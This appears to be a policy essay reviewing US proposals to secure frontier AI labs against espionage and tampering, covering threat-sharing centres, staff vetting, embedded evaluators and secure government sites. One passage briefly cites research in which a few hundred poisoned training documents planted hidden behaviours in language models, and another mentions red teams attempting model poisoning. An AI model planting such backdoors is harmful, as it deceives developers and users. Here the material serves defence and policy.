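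In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, where leading developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. Banks have had a similar centre since 1999. Firms join such centres voluntarily, and members' dues often cover much of the cost. The Trump administration backed an AI centre in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

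The idea has wide support. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance among AI security priorities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report in November, and one of its five groups of recommendations covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The chairmen of both committees are Republicans and will lose those posts in January.

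Banerjee and Aarne worry more about tampering than about distillation, the usual example of a threat firms would share information about. They cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites and code repositories. If one lab finds planted documents, its rivals have probably collected them too, and it can warn them while revealing almost nothing about its own work.

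OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, so a new centre might add little beyond the involvement of officials. Members might also hold back their best information for fear of a leak, as with the FBI's InfraGard programme. But the Forum doesn't include most small developers and isn't designed to handle classified intelligence. A centre could give live technical details to a small group and general warnings to everyone else. The large labs would probably dominate the small group, so the department should decide who gets in.

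Companies would also want legal protection, and the 2015 information-sharing law that provides it is about to expire. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June, would renew the law through 2035, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. But the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Renewal is otherwise popular and would have a better chance as a separate bill.

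### Putting the AI Security Center into law

The House Intelligence Committee has approved an annual bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The bill had apparently not become law by early December. The NSA created the centre itself, so a future director could presumably shrink or close it. That is a real possibility during a reorganisation that has already left the future of the contractor services in doubt.

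Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill, but this year's defence bill faces opposition. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version on 14 July, and the House passed its own on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a House clause on reporting faults and incidents in the Defense Department's own AI systems, but mentions none on the AI Security Center. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's text. By December, the Nvidia affair had also prompted a push to add stricter chip export controls. The centre's best chance this year is probably for negotiators to attach the whole intelligence bill to the defence bill.

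Even then, a company might not notice any difference, because the law would make the centre permanent but wouldn't necessarily oblige the NSA to help anyone. Some companies may not want to work more closely with an agency that also intercepts foreign communications, although they could stay away.

The clause would be much more useful if Congress used it to let the NSA offer its contractor services to AI companies that have no defence contracts. That would settle the legal doubt over the similar offer in NSPM-11, the June memorandum. The bill would also make the FBI disclose more about how it divides money between counterterrorism and counterintelligence. This might help just as much, because Congress could see whether the squads that catch spies are getting their share.

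### An order like the quantum directives

As Defense One noted in July, AI has no equivalent of the 2026 orders that directed the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. NSPM-11 gives the FBI no role in its security partnerships and requires very little of the other agencies.

A dedicated executive order could put the FBI in charge, require a named contact for each leading lab and set a date for a report to the president. It would bind the agencies but not the companies. Trump could sign it at once, and the agencies would pay for it out of their existing budgets.

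The budgets are also the main reason for doubt, because an order can't provide the money to hire agents. The 120-day deadline in NSPM-11 passed without any public sign of a partnership, so a second document might achieve no more. AI is also a harder case than quantum computing because AI labs mostly spend their own money, while much quantum research depends on federal grants, which let agencies set conditions and learn what the projects are.

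Still, an order would help if it made one official answerable for results. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force due to make recommendations around the start of February, could propose such an order. It is willing to set deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

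### Compulsory vetting of staff

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and later went public with fears about the pace of AI development. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Coxon, speaking to the podcaster Patrick Bet-David, was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. Coxon wants compulsory background checks and perhaps limits, similar to those in the aerospace industry, on hiring foreigners.

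NDTV's account gives no name, document or incident to support the claim, and a researcher wouldn't normally see the intelligence that could settle it. The claim isn't absurd, though. If one employee in 2,200 worked for a foreign service, a company with 5,000 staff would have about a 90% chance of employing at least one. At one in 20,000, the chance would be about 22%. Nobody has published good evidence of the true rate, so Coxon's 90% is a guess. Even if it is right, background checks might not find the spies, as the Ding case suggests.

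Last spring, Senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to the chief executives of nine AI companies. They asked how the companies vet staff, how many Chinese citizens they employ and how many of those have access to model weights (盧, 2026, *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*). They also asked whether any posts were closed to Chinese citizens, though answering yes might have exposed a company to a discrimination claim.

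A federal rule based on nationality has already worked badly. In June, the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) also cites a report that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. The article argues instead for a published framework that assesses the risk of each kind of access.

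The best argument for making vetting mandatory is that a lab that vets strictly on its own may lose recruits to rivals that don't. Delay is a bigger problem than cost, since even a thorough government investigation costs only several thousand dollars. If checks took four months and a lab hired 1,000 people a year, it would lose about 330 person-years of work annually, unless the recruits could start on something less sensitive. American investigators also can't easily interview former neighbours in Shanghai or Tehran, so checks would be weakest for the applicants they worry about most.

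A narrower law would be easier to defend. It could require checks, repeated every year or two, only for people who can access model weights, whatever their nationality. Anyone who failed would be told why and could appeal, as port workers can. If the law covered 200 people at each lab, the cost and delay would be small. But it would not cover most of the staff who know a lab's training methods.

### Government staff inside companies

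Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

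The bill is about unsafe models, but it could also help against spies. An evaluator who works in a lab every day will soon learn whether engineers keep the weights where the security policy says. An evaluator with a clearance could also receive a classified warning and know whom to tell, although the agency that owned the intelligence would still have to agree to share it. Feith wants counterintelligence to be part of any federal framework for advanced AI, and this bill would be a natural place for it.

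Each evaluator is also one more person who could steal from a lab. If the same official moved between several labs, a foreign service could learn about all of them by recruiting that one person. Employees, especially those on visas, might speak less freely with a federal official in the building. The evaluators would therefore need checks at least as strict as those for the lab's own staff, and written limits on what they could pass to other agencies.

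OpenAI's private alternative involves the same trade-off. In November it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from safety researchers that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. The critics reasonably call these limits a retreat from the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, but a counterintelligence officer would probably find most of them sensible.

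It isn't clear that the government could supply the evaluators. Under the SAFE AI Act, much of the work would fall to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff now report to the White House. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews. He and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November under which the NSA would review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days. That would keep the reviewers out of the labs but do little to show them how a lab protects its weights.

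Smaller firms fear such rules because large companies can absorb the cost more easily. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns about "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The SAFE AI Act is aimed at the few companies that build the most advanced models, and the risk is smaller if the duties apply only to them.

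A bigger weakness is that most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed it in spring 2027, the evaluators would not arrive until autumn 2028. Companies that want outsiders with broad access sooner will have to invite them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that the law require evaluators with employee-like access, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

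### Joint work towards SL5

Because a company is unlikely to reach SL5 alone, Gekker and colleagues recommend joint investment in security measures that a single firm couldn't justify commercially. Their experts ranked such partnerships sixth in importance. This is one of the recommendations that could bring business to Irregular, so the ranking deserves some caution.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that teams from the intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' infrastructure while private security firms try to poison their models. They also suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary security frameworks and that the government's research agencies fund work on detecting tampered models. A small developer that could never afford SL5 would still benefit from the published results.

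The best argument for using taxpayers' money to protect some of the world's most valuable companies is that a foreign military with a stolen model would be a problem for the public as well as the company. It would be fair for the companies to pay for their own buildings, staff and lost time, and for the government to pay for what only it can provide, such as teams that simulate attacks and know how foreign intelligence services work. NSA staff who test a lab would learn a lot about its defences, so any testing agreement should forbid the agency to use that knowledge for other purposes.

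Slower research may matter more to the companies than money. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over its closest rival. Full SL5, with its isolated networks and strict checks on staff, would probably cause a much longer delay. Foreign researchers could still take part in principle, but they would presumably be harder to vet. It makes more sense to start with the exercises, which take weeks, and leave the isolated networks until a lab has a model that justifies them.

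### Moving the most sensitive work to government sites

The most ambitious proposal, from Belfield, would move advanced AI development out of ordinary company buildings and into heavily secured sites, where a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies would train the largest models. It would begin with a pilot and gradually take in the remaining projects. Companies would join to get enough advanced chips. He thinks institutions on this scale could take years or decades to build.

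The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that is not law, would move in this direction more cautiously. It would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, and could consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against superintelligence, welcomes this.

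A single site would be easier to guard than a dozen companies, and the government could vet everyone who worked there. But a spy who got in would have access to everything, as Soviet agents did at Los Alamos. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and no national laboratory has that much to spare. Staffing is another obstacle. The House intelligence bill would cut off intelligence funding for national laboratories unless they restricted access for citizens of certain countries. If China is on the list, as seems very likely, some of the people who know how to build the models couldn't work there. A project that included allies would at least keep the British and Canadian researchers.

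A small part of this idea is practical now. Cleared specialists at a national laboratory could test whether an AI company's model can help to design a nuclear or biological weapon. Homeland Security Newswire points out that such a test may itself release export-controlled information to whoever runs it, so these specialists are better placed to do it than a mixed team in San Francisco. Anthropic did some nuclear testing with the Energy Department before the two fell out. Training and ordinary research could stay where they are.

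### What existing law allows

The president would not need Congress to issue an order that follows the quantum model. Agencies could also appoint contacts for important companies, as Feith proposes, and run joint exercises with willing labs. Homeland Security could help firms set up an information-sharing centre, although companies would share less if the 2015 law lapsed. All of this would still need staff and money, which Congress controls.

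The compulsory measures need new legislation. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Greene v. McElroy* suggests that vetting needs clear authority from Congress. The Defense Department could make some checks a condition of its contracts, but only companies that wanted the contracts would have to accept the checks. A company can invite government evaluators in, but no agency has a general power to station them there.

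| Proposal | Companies covered, and trigger | Can a company refuse? | Who leads and pays | Foreign staff | What it would fix | Possible under existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feith's threshold | Firms whose technology officials judge to be strategic | Yes | Intelligence agencies and FBI; presumably taxpayers | Judged by access and conduct | No agency notices a firm without a contract | Mostly |
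| Sharing centre | Developers that join | Yes | Homeland Security; probably members | No rules | Rivals miss each other's warnings | Yes, with weaker protection if the 2015 law lapses |
| AI Security Center in law | No new companies as it stands | Yes | NSA; taxpayers | No rules for companies | The NSA could close the centre | No |
| Order on the quantum model | Those the order names | Yes | FBI; existing budgets | Depends on the order | Nobody is clearly in charge | Yes |
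| Compulsory vetting | Undecided; could be limited to staff who can reach weights | No | Undecided | Anything from equal checks to hiring limits | Most AI staff are unvetted | No |
| Government staff inside companies | Developers of the most advanced models, before use or release | No | Commerce Department; presumably taxpayers | No published rules | Officials can't see how labs work | Only by invitation |
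| Joint work towards SL5 | A few willing labs | Yes | Nobody yet; costs shared | Stricter checks near the weights | Companies can't stop a leading state alone | Yes, if there is money |
| Government sites | The largest training runs, or only dangerous tests | In a pilot, yes | Probably the Energy Department; costs shared | Probably strict limits | Company sites and staff are hard to secure | Pilots and tests only |
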